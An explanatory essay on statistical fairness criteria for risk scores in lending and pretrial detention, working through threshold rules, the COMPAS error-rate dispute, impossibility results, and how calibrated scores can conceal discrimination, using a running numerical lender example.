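Suppose preventing a crime is worth 100 units. Detaining most defendants does 50 units of harm, but detaining a single parent does 70 because it also harms the children. The thresholds are then 50% and 70%, so at a risk of 60% the judge releases a single parent but detains most other defendants. Corbett-Davies and Goel give single parents as an example of a group for whom policymakers might reasonably set a different threshold. An analyst who looked only at risk would report a double standard, even though the judge weighed harms against benefits in the same way for everyone.

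Race is a harder case. Citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, they allow that detaining a black defendant might, hypothetically, do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify a higher threshold for black defendants. This could happen, for example, if a neighbourhood that has already lost many working adults to jail suffers more from losing another. But if a court measured harm by lost wages, the same reasoning would set a lower threshold for poor defendants than for rich ones, because the poor have less pay to lose. That seems plainly unjust, so somebody has to decide which harms count before anyone uses the formula. The harm of detaining a particular person is also hard to estimate, which is partly why the 2017 paper uses one figure for everybody.

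The premise also leaves out who bears the burden of a decision and who benefits. When a doctor orders a diabetes test, the patient bears the inconvenience and gets the benefit. When a judge detains a defendant, the defendant bears most of the burden and other people are safer. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that burdens and benefits often stay within one community. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, and a borrower who defaults faces penalties and a damaged credit record. If that is right, and the burdens are about the same for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community. This is a decent answer to the worry that one group is burdened for another group's safety, but a weaker answer to the objection that some defendants who would have committed no crime are jailed anyway.

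### Loans that change the borrower

Immediate utility is called "immediate" because it leaves out long-term effects, which can be large in lending. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose loans raise the credit scores of borrowers who repay and lower the scores of those who default. Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, the same ratio as in the paper's experiments. By the algebra above, a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the risk of default is below 75 / 225, or 33%.

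Under policy 1, the average score in group B goes up by 6.75 points, because everyone in B who gets a loan has a risk of 10% or 30%. Under policy 2, the lender also makes loans to the 400 members of B with a 50% risk, and the group's average goes down by 8.25 points, so more generous lending can leave a group worse off.

Liu and colleagues prove that a bank that maximises profit with one threshold for everybody never lowers a group's average score, as long as it only makes loans that raise the borrower's expected score. They find this condition plausible because a bank loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when one repays. The lender in the running example doesn't meet the condition, since it would lend at a risk of 35%, where borrowers' scores fall on average. It does no harm only because nobody in the table has a risk between 33% and 40%.

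A stricter bank has the opposite problem, because it refuses people whom a loan would help. If a bank earned $1,000 on a good loan and lost $4,000 on a bad one, it would refuse everyone with a risk of 20% or more. Yet a loan would raise the scores of applicants with a 30% risk by 7.5 points on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that in such cases the disadvantaged group's threshold should be set to raise its average score as much as possible, within a limit on how much profit the bank gives up. Lending to the 200 members of B with a 30% risk would cost this bank $100,000. The case for intervening is stronger if the bank also underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it then lends to too few of them even by its own standards. Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, and they follow the effects for only one round of loans.

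A more generous policy may cost the lender nothing in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender whose applicants come back later. A loan to someone exactly at the lender's threshold breaks even on average today. If the borrower repays, they return as a safer customer, and if they default, the lender can turn them away next time. The lender therefore gains by lending to people slightly riskier than the usual formula allows.

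The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit-score data. Their lender earned 1 unit on a good loan and lost 5 on a bad one, so it started with a cut-off at a default risk of about 17% for both black and white applicants. They then gave increasing weight to lowering the refusal rate of the worse-off group. The cut-off for black applicants started at a credit score of about 655, and the lender had no reason to stop lowering it until it reached about 620, 580 or 550, depending on whether repaying a loan raised a credit score by 37.5, 75 or 150 points respectively. Higher scores mean lower risk, so a lower cut-off is more lenient. The cut-off for white applicants did not change.

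This is a problem for the third premise, but a smaller one for the idea of a common standard. In the model, white applicants just past the cut-off also become better customers after a loan, so the lender gains from being more lenient with either group. The result is stronger evidence that the one-round threshold is too strict than that the groups need different thresholds. The results also depended on the fairness goal. When Valdrighi and colleagues asked the lender to close the gap between the groups instead, it became stricter with white applicants, and it did best financially when it put no weight on fairness.

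A decision rule can also change how people behave. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a theoretical model by Hu and Chen in which separate hiring thresholds encourage an under-represented group to invest in education and training, until the separate thresholds are no longer necessary. They also warn that police officers and prosecutors might change their behavior to compensate for a new bail tool. A table of risks doesn't show such effects, and Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that they are difficult to quantify.

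### Limited budgets and cautious lenders

A limited budget alone doesn't undermine the single threshold. If the lender has enough capital for only 500 loans, it makes the most money by lending to the 500 applicants with a 10% risk and refusing everyone else. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, propose a similar rule for services such as intensive care, where the people at highest risk get the scarce places. They compare the threshold they would prefer if places were unlimited with the threshold that would just fill the available places, and use whichever is higher. In more than 80% of the configurations they tested, the number of places determined the threshold. That percentage partly reflects how tight they made the limits, but it suggests that careful reasoning about costs may not change the threshold a full hospital uses.

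Budgets cause more problems when people also care who gets the loans. The 500 safest applicants are 400 members of A and 100 members of B. Suppose a government wants more of the money to reach group B. The lender could lend to the 200 members of B with a 30% risk instead of 200 members of A with a 10% risk, but it would make $200,000 less profit. The optimality proof doesn't show whether this is worth doing, because it is based only on the lender's profit.

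In the 2023 review, Corbett-Davies and Goel prove a more general result for such cases, with college admissions as the main example. Members of an admissions committee may agree on which applicants are stronger within each group but disagree about how much diversity matters. Any efficient policy then has a threshold within each group, and the thresholds may differ between groups. A policy is efficient if no other policy is at least as good in every member's view and better in at least one member's. A single threshold is one of many possibilities, and the choice among them depends on the committee's values.

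The derivation also assumes that the decision maker cares only about averages. Suppose a lender estimates a 35% risk for 100 applicants from a familiar group and for 100 from an unfamiliar one. It expects to make $25,000 from each set. But it has so little data on the unfamiliar group that their real risk could just as easily be 20%, which would earn it $100,000, or 50%, which would lose it $50,000. A cautious lender might refuse the second set, and so apply a stricter threshold to the group it knows less about. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention risk aversion as a possible reason to depart from a simple threshold rule. It is an uncomfortable defence of treating groups differently, because the groups that lenders have the least data on are often the ones they have excluded in the past.

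### Equal standards or good consequences

Someone could accept the first three premises and still deny that equal risk is the right basis for equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and colleagues cite Sonja Starr, a legal scholar who has argued that statistical predictions about individuals are too imprecise to justify their use, particularly in sentencing and parole. They also quote Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, who said equal justice has to be "individualized justice". Under policy 1, half of the applicants the lender refuses at the 50% level would have repaid, and they have an obvious complaint.

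The natural reply is that nobody could have told them apart from the others in advance, since r(x) already uses everything the lender could know. A judge without a statistical tool has to guess too. This reply is strongest when the court can only detain or release defendants. It is weaker if the court could instead supervise them in the community, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues say might be both fairer and more effective.

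To deal with the problems of costs and side effects, Corbett-Davies and Goel instead say policymakers should state the costs openly and choose thresholds accordingly, while leaving the risk estimates alone. If a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a violent crime, the estimate should stay at 20% whatever anyone thinks the judge should do, because changing it to get a fairer result would hide a policy choice inside a prediction.

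The 2023 version goes further and judges policies by their consequences. On this view, a single threshold is right in cases like diabetes screening, where people broadly agree on the values and one patient's test doesn't affect anyone else. In other cases, the paper recommends that decision makers list their goals and face the trade-offs between them, much as legislators do. It cites surveys of Americans on how algorithms should balance competing goals when allocating government benefits. It acknowledges that this approach is hard work and doesn't scale easily, whereas a programmer can check a formal definition of fairness automatically.

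This approach makes the single threshold less of a principle. If only consequences matter, separate thresholds are acceptable for single parents, and in theory for racial groups, whenever the harms differ enough. Someone who holds the fourth premise for its own sake would object to the racial thresholds even if they did more good. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that people may prefer some procedures on principle. They add that a procedure can itself have good consequences, for example if patients have more trust in doctors who don't consider race in their decisions.

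## Equal error rates: why a single threshold breaks them

A single threshold gives equally risky people the same decision, but the rate of a given kind of error usually differs between groups. ProPublica's complaint about such differences in COMPAS set off much of the later research on error rates.

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica's team compared the scores of defendants in Broward County with their arrests over the next two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported that the scores predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. To see who bore the mistakes, the team split the ten-point scale in two and counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, gives the results with some of the counts behind them:

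| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Labelled lower risk, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |

So the false positive rate was almost twice as high for black defendants, and the false negative rate was much higher for white ones.

Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, responded by calculating the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants labelled higher risk who were rearrested. In ProPublica's data, the PPV was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct given the data. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that the two groups' PPVs were roughly equal at ProPublica's cut-off and at every higher one. She also found that the gap in error rates persisted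 at higher cut-offs, including one that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

Neither side noticed a flaw in the data. ProPublica's arrest records ended in the spring of 2016, so nobody scored after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Of the people scored after that date, ProPublica kept those who were rearrested and dropped those who weren't. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) counts 998 people whom ProPublica should have left out. Removing them lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

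| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people with no new arrest, and the mistake added no such people. The false negative rates hardly change, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Northpointe's defence looks slightly weaker, since the gap in PPV grows from about 4 points to 6. Barenstein also found lower rearrest rates at every COMPAS score, which matters to anyone who treats the published rates as actual probabilities.

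### How the base rate ties the errors together

Chouldechova showed that simple arithmetic links the two sides' numbers. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pN, and a rule with false negative rate FNR correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't have the outcome gives

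FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This holds for any rule that flags somebody correctly, whether a computer or a judge applies it. If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. (The exception is a rule that never flags anyone wrongly, which has a false positive rate of zero in both groups.)

ProPublica's original figures fit the formula to within rounding. It gives a false positive rate of 1.04 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 44% for black defendants and 0.64 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23% for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would produce much of this gap. If COMPAS had the same PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%) for both groups, the false positive rates would still be 42% and 26%.

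### Policy 1: one threshold, two error rates

The lender in the running example knows everyone's true risk, so its error rates can't come from a bad model. Under policy 1 it refuses everyone with a risk of 40% or more. The table covers only good applicants, meaning those who would have repaid.

| True risk | Good applicants in A | Good applicants in B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 90 | Approve |
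| 30% | 210 | 140 | Approve |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | Refuse |
| 70% | 30 | 90 | Refuse |
| Total | 700 | 520 | |
| Refused | 130 (18.6%) | 290 (55.8%) | |

The false positive rate is three times as high in group B as in group A, even though the scores are calibrated and applicants with the same risk get the same decision. The false negative rate is higher in A, at 43% compared with 15% in B. A larger share of the good applicants in B look like bad ones, and the lender has no information that would separate them.

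Equal base rates wouldn't necessarily equalize error rates. A group of 1,000 applicants who all had a 30% risk would have the same base rate as group A, yet the lender would refuse none of them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with two simulated populations that have equal average risk. One has more high-risk people, so a single threshold leads to more detentions and more false positives in that population. This problem, called infra-marginality, also affects tests of human decisions.

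The size of the gap depends on where the lender puts its cut-off. If it refused everyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more, the false positive rates would be 49% in A and 83% in B. With a cut-off of 60%, they would be 4% and 17%. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, criticise measures that depend on a cut-off because a credit model can look more or less fair when a bank changes how much risk it accepts, even though the scores stay the same.

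### The impossibility theorem

Chouldechova's formula applies to yes-or-no labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

1. The score is calibrated in the strict sense, so that in each group a share s of the people with score s have the outcome.
2. People who don't have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
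3. People who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof needs only one equation per group. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. Let x be the average score of the members without the outcome and y the average score of the members with it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, or

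x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

Conditions 2 and 3 require both groups to have the same x and the same y. If p differs between the groups, so does p/(1 − p), and both equations can hold only when 1 − y = 0. Then y = 100% and x = 0%, which means prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and a score can meet all three conditions, for instance by giving everyone the base rate. A more useful score may still not meet them all.

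Under policy 1, the average score of applicants who repay is 24% in group A and 41% in group B. The average score of those who default is 43% in group A and 55% in group B. The theorem implies that no rescoring of these applicants could close both gaps between the groups and keep the scores calibrated.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of their theorem. As the allowed violations shrink to zero, the data must get closer to one of the two exceptions. This leaves some room in practice, because a regulator might tolerate violations well above zero. The theorem also doesn't prevent a lender from keeping calibrated scores and applying different thresholds to them, as policy 2 does.

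### An accounting identity

An impossibility theorem doesn't show how far a real score must fall short. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer that question for scores that are right for the population as a whole, so that among everyone with score s, a share s has the outcome. For such a score,

w₀B₀ + w₁B₁ + C = MSE × (q₁ − q₀).

B₀ is the gap between the groups' average scores among people without the outcome (group B minus group A), and B₁ is the same gap among people with it. C measures miscalibration by subtracting group A's outcome rate from group B's at each score, with more weight on scores that many members of both groups receive. MSE is the score's average squared error. Group B's share of the people with the outcome is q₁, and its share of the people without it is q₀. The weight w₁ is larger when many people have the outcome and both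 groups make up a good part of them, and w₀ works the same way for people without the outcome.

The proof splits the covariance between group and outcome in two ways, first by score and then by outcome. If B₀, B₁ and C are all zero, then either MSE is zero (perfect prediction) or q₁ equals q₀ (equal base rates). The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues follows.

In the running example, group B makes up 61.5% of the defaulters and 42.6% of the good applicants, and the average squared error of the true-risk scores is 0.192. The right-hand side is therefore 0.036. Since the scores are calibrated in each group, C is zero and the gaps in average score account for the whole amount, with 0.025 for good applicants and 0.011 for defaulters.

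Suppose the lender instead gave all 2,000 applicants the same score of 39%, their overall default rate. The gaps in average score would vanish, but the score would be miscalibrated, because 30% of the members of A default and 48% of the members of B. Discarding information in this way would raise the squared error to 0.238 and the total to 0.045, and it would replace one kind of unfairness with a larger amount of another.

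Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side a "total unfairness budget" and conclude that accuracy and fairness go together. Their experiments on the COMPAS data fit the formula. Giving the models more features lowered the total, while penalising a model for unequal average scores worsened its calibration and raised the total. They also use the identity to explain Bell and colleagues' earlier finding that several fairness criteria can often be nearly met at once if the model is accurate enough.

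The name is a little too strong, though, because the terms can be positive or negative and so can cancel. Terms that favour different groups can also have the same sign. Policy 1's score gaps count against good applicants in B, while the flat 39% score is too favourable to B, yet both add to the total. A smaller total therefore doesn't necessarily leave any particular group better off. The link with accuracy also weakens when the outcome is a quantity, such as the amount a borrower repays. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case of that kind in which an imperfect score is calibrated and balanced even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

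### What equal rates cost the lender

Policy 2 brings the false positive rates together by refusing members of B only from a risk of 60%.

| | Policy 1, A | Policy 1, B | Policy 2, A | Policy 2, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 18.6% | 55.8% | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| False negative rate | 43% | 15% | 43% | 56% |
| Value | 50 | 130 | 50 | 90 |

This rule achieves exact demographic parity and nearly equal false positive rates, but the lender refuses the 200 members of A with a 50% risk and lends to the 400 members of B with the same risk. The lender's total value falls from 180 to 140, a loss of $200,000 at $5,000 a unit. The false negative rates still differ, but B's is now higher.

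Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that group-specific thresholds are the best way to meet either requirement. If a court must detain the same share of each group, it prevents the most crime by detaining the riskiest members of each, and the risk threshold will usually differ between groups.

When false positive rates must be equal across groups, the best policy is a threshold rule within each group. Suppose a court detains ten people with a 20% risk while releasing many from the same group with a 60% risk. Releasing the ten removes eight expected false positives, and detaining twenty of the riskier people adds eight, so the group's false positive rate stays the same. The swap is expected to allow two more crimes and prevent twelve. A similar swap improves any policy that isn't a threshold rule within each group. The proof assumes that people are spread smoothly over all levels of risk.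 The groups' thresholds could happen to be the same, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues consider that unlikely.

Neither requirement guarantees that the worse-off group gains much. Many applicants in the example share the same risk, so the lender must refuse some of them at random to make the false positive rates exactly equal. It could follow policy 2 and also refuse about 13 of the 400 members of B with a 50% risk. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 18.6%, and the total value would be about 141. But the lender earns slightly more, about 142.5, by refusing everyone in A with a risk of 30% or more and about 325 of those 400 members of B. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 48.6%. Compared with policy 1, the lender turns away 210 more good applicants from A and only about 37 fewer from B. A regulator who demanded equal rates and let the lender choose the method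 might get this result.

### The cost in Broward County

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the practical drawbacks of such requirements using ProPublica's records on 3,377 black and white defendants. They trained a model, without using race, on 70% of the data to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years. They then used the rest to compare rules that each detained 30% of defendants, the share with a COMPAS violence score of 5 or more. They averaged the results over 100 random splits.

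With a single threshold, the court would detain 39% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who didn't go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 31% and 14%. Each of three parity requirements removed one kind of disparity, but at the cost of releasing more dangerous defendants:

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime |
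|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The last column gives the relative increase in violent crime by released defendants, so 9% means nine more crimes for every hundred. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk person means releasing a high-risk one.

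The exact percentages may be off because the sample probably contains too many violent reoffenders. It included anyone arrested for a violent offense within two years, but included other people only if they had spent two years at liberty. Barenstein found this flaw in both ProPublica's main file and its violent-crime file. It's unclear how much this changes the comparison between rules, but it doesn't affect the direction of the result, since the single threshold is by construction the best rule for public safety.

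### Credit scores

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) studied the same trade-off in lending, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003. They defined a defaulter as anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. Their hypothetical lender broke even at a default risk of 18%, which corresponds to a score of 620, a common cut-off for prime-rate loans.

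In the definitions of "equal opportunity" and "equalized odds", approval is the positive decision, so both need translating into the lending terms used earlier. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the same share of non-defaulters in every group, which in those terms means equal false positive rates. Equalized odds also requires equal false negative rates.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
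|---|---|
| A separate score cut-off for each race, all at an 18% risk | 100% |
| One score cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal false positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equal false positive and false negative rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The same score went with different default rates in different groups, so only the most profitable of these rules applies a single threshold to risk. Equalising the false positive rates cost the lender less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalising both error rates cost much more, because the scores predicted default better for white people than for the other groups. The lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group it could predict worst, partly by making some decisions at random.

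Hardt and colleagues don't regard unequal error rates as proof of unfairness. They describe two situations that produce exactly the same statistics. In one, the most accurate score uses race or a proxy for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ by race. Most people would judge the two scores differently, but no test that uses only scores, outcomes and group membership can distinguish them.

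### Do unequal error rates wrong anyone?

The complaint against policy 1 is that it refuses more than half of the good applicants in group B, compared with fewer than a fifth in group A. As Kleinberg and colleagues put it, the good applicants in group B have done nothing to warrant their higher scores.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that calibration concerns what a decision maker should believe about someone, whereas fairness usually concerns what the decision maker does. She prefers to compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it can reflect how seriously a decision maker takes each kind of mistake. A higher ratio for one group may mean that the decision maker is less concerned about wrongly refusing its members. Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in itself.

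Under Policy 1, the lender wrongly refuses 130 members of A and wrongly approves 130, a ratio of one to one. In B it wrongly refuses 290 and wrongly approves 70, more than four to one. This difference would certainly arouse her suspicion, but she would be mistaken, because the lender puts the same dollar value on each kind of mistake in both groups. Groups nearly always differ in their risk distributions, so comparing these ratios would raise suspicion almost everywhere. The comparison is more useful for judging a human official whose threshold nobody can see than a lender that has published its rule.

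Long rejects equal false positive rates as a standard of fairness altogether. He imagines a teacher who gives each paper in two sections of a course an A or a B. The first section has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. In both sections, 80% of the Bs the teacher gives are correct. But 2 of the 20 students who deserve an A in the first section get a B, or 10%, compared with 4 of 10 in the second, or 40%. One of those four, Filbert, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade because of his section.

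Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other section, since a B is just as likely to be wrong there. Long argues that nobody has a complaint of unfairness based on a difference between groups unless it gives someone a reason to prefer being in the other group.

The example is less clear than it looks. The teacher's As are right 90% of the time in the first section and only 60% in the second, so the grades aren't fully calibrated. There must also be a reason why papers that deserve an A do so much worse in the second section. They may look weaker, in which case Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section. But the teacher may instead expect less of the second section and mark accordingly. In that case, Filbert has good reason to prefer the first section, where the same paper might have earned an A.

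Policy 1 supports Long's argument better, provided that the lender doesn't use an applicant's group to estimate risk. The lender would then refuse an applicant with a 50% risk whichever group they belonged to. If the lender does use group membership, changing an applicant's group could change the decision. Long would say that which evidence a decision maker may use is a separate question. He is probably right, but his argument then doesn't settle every case in which error rates differ.

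He next imagines a city that gives cash to people with a high risk of rearrest, to help them stay out of trouble. Black defendants in Broward County have the higher rearrest rate, so a single threshold would again give them the higher false positive rate. To equalise those rates, the city would have to raise the threshold for black defendants and deny them money that it gives to equally risky white defendants, which seems perverse. A defender of equal error rates could restrict the demand to decisions that harm people, but would then be relying on a judgment about who needs protection, which doesn't come from the error rates.

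Long also explains why equal error rates seem so attractive. If a lender knew who would repay but had too few loans for all of them, it should give each of them the same chance of getting one, and that would make the false positive rates equal. Real lenders don't know who will repay, so they can only treat people according to the risk they can see.

The philosopher Brian Hedden reaches a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with a thought experiment about coins. Each person in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm predicts the result from the label alone. The algorithm seems fair to both rooms. Yet if the rooms hold different mixtures of coins, it can fail nearly every statistical test of fairness, including equal false positive rates, while remaining calibrated. The lender's table is an example if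 we treat each applicant as a coin and default as heads.

Nobody is responsible for the weight of a coin, but a history of exclusion may have raised the default risks in group B, and that difference might matter. In *Just Machines*, Castro (2022) argues that calibration and equal false positive rates share a deeper flaw, because both track only formal fairness, the equal and impartial application of rules. An impartial rule can still repeat an injustice, for example when it predicts arrests for crimes that black and white people commit equally often but for which police arrest black people more. This is a good objection to treating Hedden's algorithm as a model of a just lender, but a weaker argument for equal error rates as the remedy, since they don't measure past injustice either.

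Hardt and colleagues offer a practical defence that doesn't depend on any of this. When a lender can't tell good applicants from bad ones in some group, the good ones normally bear the consequences. Requiring equal false positive rates shifts this "burden of uncertainty" to the lender, which, unlike the applicants, can invest in better data. The argument works best where the problem is poor data and the decision maker bears the burden. A court that had to equalise its rates would pass much of the burden to crime victims and to the low-risk defendants it detained instead. The lender in the running example would find it cheapest to pass much of the burden to good applicants in group A.

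Long accepts that error rates can matter indirectly. They may be a symptom of miscalibration, and so a reason to look into how a court makes its decisions. They may also affect how much harm each mistake does, as in the earlier example of a neighbourhood that has already lost many adults to jail. This could justify a higher threshold for its residents, but the right adjustment would depend on how much damage the detentions do, and would make the error rates equal only by coincidence.

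## How a calibrated score can still discriminate

The algorithm in Hedden's thought experiment uses everything there is to know about each coin. A lender can ignore much of what it knows about its applicants and still produce calibrated scores, and Policy 3 exploits this.

### Averaging away the differences

Suppose the lender picks some members of one group and gives each of them a score equal to their average risk, m. On average, a share m of them will default. The new score is therefore calibrated, because calibration requires only that the score match the default rate among people who share it. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a decision maker can use such averaging to move people across a threshold. The group's average score stays at the base rate, but the individual scores bunch around it. In group A the true risks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, while under policy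 3 the scores have a standard deviation of zero.

The lender would normally refuse an applicant with a 50% risk, but it can approve the same applicant if it averages their risk with that of enough safer applicants. Merging the 200 members of A who have a 50% risk with only 67 of those who have a 10% risk brings their average just under the 40% cut-off. Policy 3 merges the whole group, so everyone in A scores 30% and the lender approves them all, including 300 people with a risk of 50% or more. It refuses all 700 members of B whose risk is 50% or more.

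The same method can harm a group. If the lender scores A accurately but gives every member of B the group's average risk of 48%, it refuses all of B. Those refused include 300 people with a risk of 10% or 30%, of whom 230 would have repaid.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 3 | Everyone in B scores 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in A | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Refused in B | 700 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Lender's loss compared with policy 1 | | $250,000 | $250,000 |

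Giving every member of a group the group's average risk score helps its risky members if the average is below the cut-off and hurts its safe members if the average is above it. The lender loses money either way, so both count as taste-based discrimination in Becker's sense.

A calibrated score can discriminate even when the groups have the same base rate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In their example, 20% of each group, black and white, would reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a risk score of 30% or more. He uses prior arrests and other information to sort black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but gives every white defendant a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, but he detains the riskiest black defendants and no white ones.

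### Redlining

Policy 3 works only if the lender knows each applicant's group, but redlining had a similar effect without that knowledge. As Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe it, lenders deliberately judged applicants by coarse information, usually their neighbourhood, to deny loans to creditworthy members of minorities. These applicants often lived in areas with low average incomes, so a lender could ignore their own incomes and credit histories and turn them away under a policy of not serving such areas.

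A neighbourhood score is calibrated if members of both groups who live in the same area default at the same rate. Suppose the applicants in the running example live in two areas, North and South, as follows:

| True risk | A, North | A, South | B, North | B, South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 260 | 40 | 60 | 140 |
| 50% | 120 | 80 | 40 | 360 |
| 70% | 20 | 80 | 0 | 300 |
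| Total | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| Default rate | 24% | 54% | 24% | 54% |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |

The lender gives everyone their area's default rate as a score and keeps its 40% cut-off. It refuses 20% of A and 80% of B. In B, it turns away 140 people whose own risk is below 40% and lends to 40 whose risk is above it. In A, those numbers are 40 and 140. The lender makes $200,000 less than under policy 1.

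A lender could also arrive at this table by accident. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that inexperienced designers may simply forget to include important predictors.

### Why scores and outcomes can't expose averaging

An auditor who has only the lender's scores and repayment records can't tell whether the lender followed policy 3 or really knew nothing about the individual members of A. In either case, the records show that all 1,000 members of A scored 30% and that 300 of them defaulted.

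Corbett-Davies and colleagues took a set of true risks, added random noise, and fitted a standard statistical model to predict outcomes from the noisy values. The new scores were calibrated, but so tightly bunched that nobody crossed the decision threshold. Without more information, an auditor couldn't tell whether the original data were noisy or someone had added the noise on purpose.

Checking how well the score ranks people within each group helps a little. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random person who has the outcome scores higher than a random person who doesn't, counting ties as half. Under policy 3, the AUC is 50% in A, no better than chance, and 70% in B. This should make an auditor suspicious, but a lender with no data on A would get the same result. Honest scores can also have unequal AUCs, as the true risks in the example do, with 76%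 in A and 70% in B.

A group's false positive rate can fall because its risk scores have become less informative. Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the risk of violent reoffending for defendants in Broward County, then averaged the scores of larger and larger sets of low-risk and high-risk black defendants. With a 25% detention threshold, the false positive rate for black defendants fell to the white rate only when the AUC of their scores had dropped from 76% to 57%. The black defendants still detained at that point were "simply unlucky" rather than the riskiest. This undermines the hope of Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal false positive rates would encourage decision makers to collect better data, since they can also equalize the rates by throwing data away. Poor data didn't cause the higher rate for black defendants either, because the original scores were slightly more informative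 for them than for white defendants.

To detect averaging, an auditor needs the information behind the scores. With each applicant's income and credit history, the auditor can build another model and check whether it predicts different risks for people to whom the lender gave the same score. Under policy 3, knowing who owns a home would be enough, as in the multicalibration example.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues built a model for Broward County that had an AUC of 75%, compared with 73% for COMPAS. They found no evidence that any organisation had deliberately left out information. COMPAS was also at a disadvantage for two innocent reasons. Its scores have only ten levels, and its developer didn't train it specifically for Broward County.

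A small gain in AUC doesn't show who was affected, so an auditor should also count how many people in each group get different decisions from the two models. The auditor also needs the data that the lender could have used but left out of its model. If the lender never asked about income, its files won't show what difference income would have made.

### Thin credit files

Credit scores are less informative about some groups even when nobody discards information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied this using TransUnion credit records for 50 million consumers. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses, and used the credit bureau's estimates of income.

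To get around selective labels, they used the other debts that most rejected mortgage applicants have. They checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. By this measure, the AUC of a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes than for the rest.

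They then tested whether better modelling would close these gaps. They trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 variables from the credit reports. Training a separate model for each group made almost no difference, and neither did reweighting the data so that the smaller group counted as much as the larger one.

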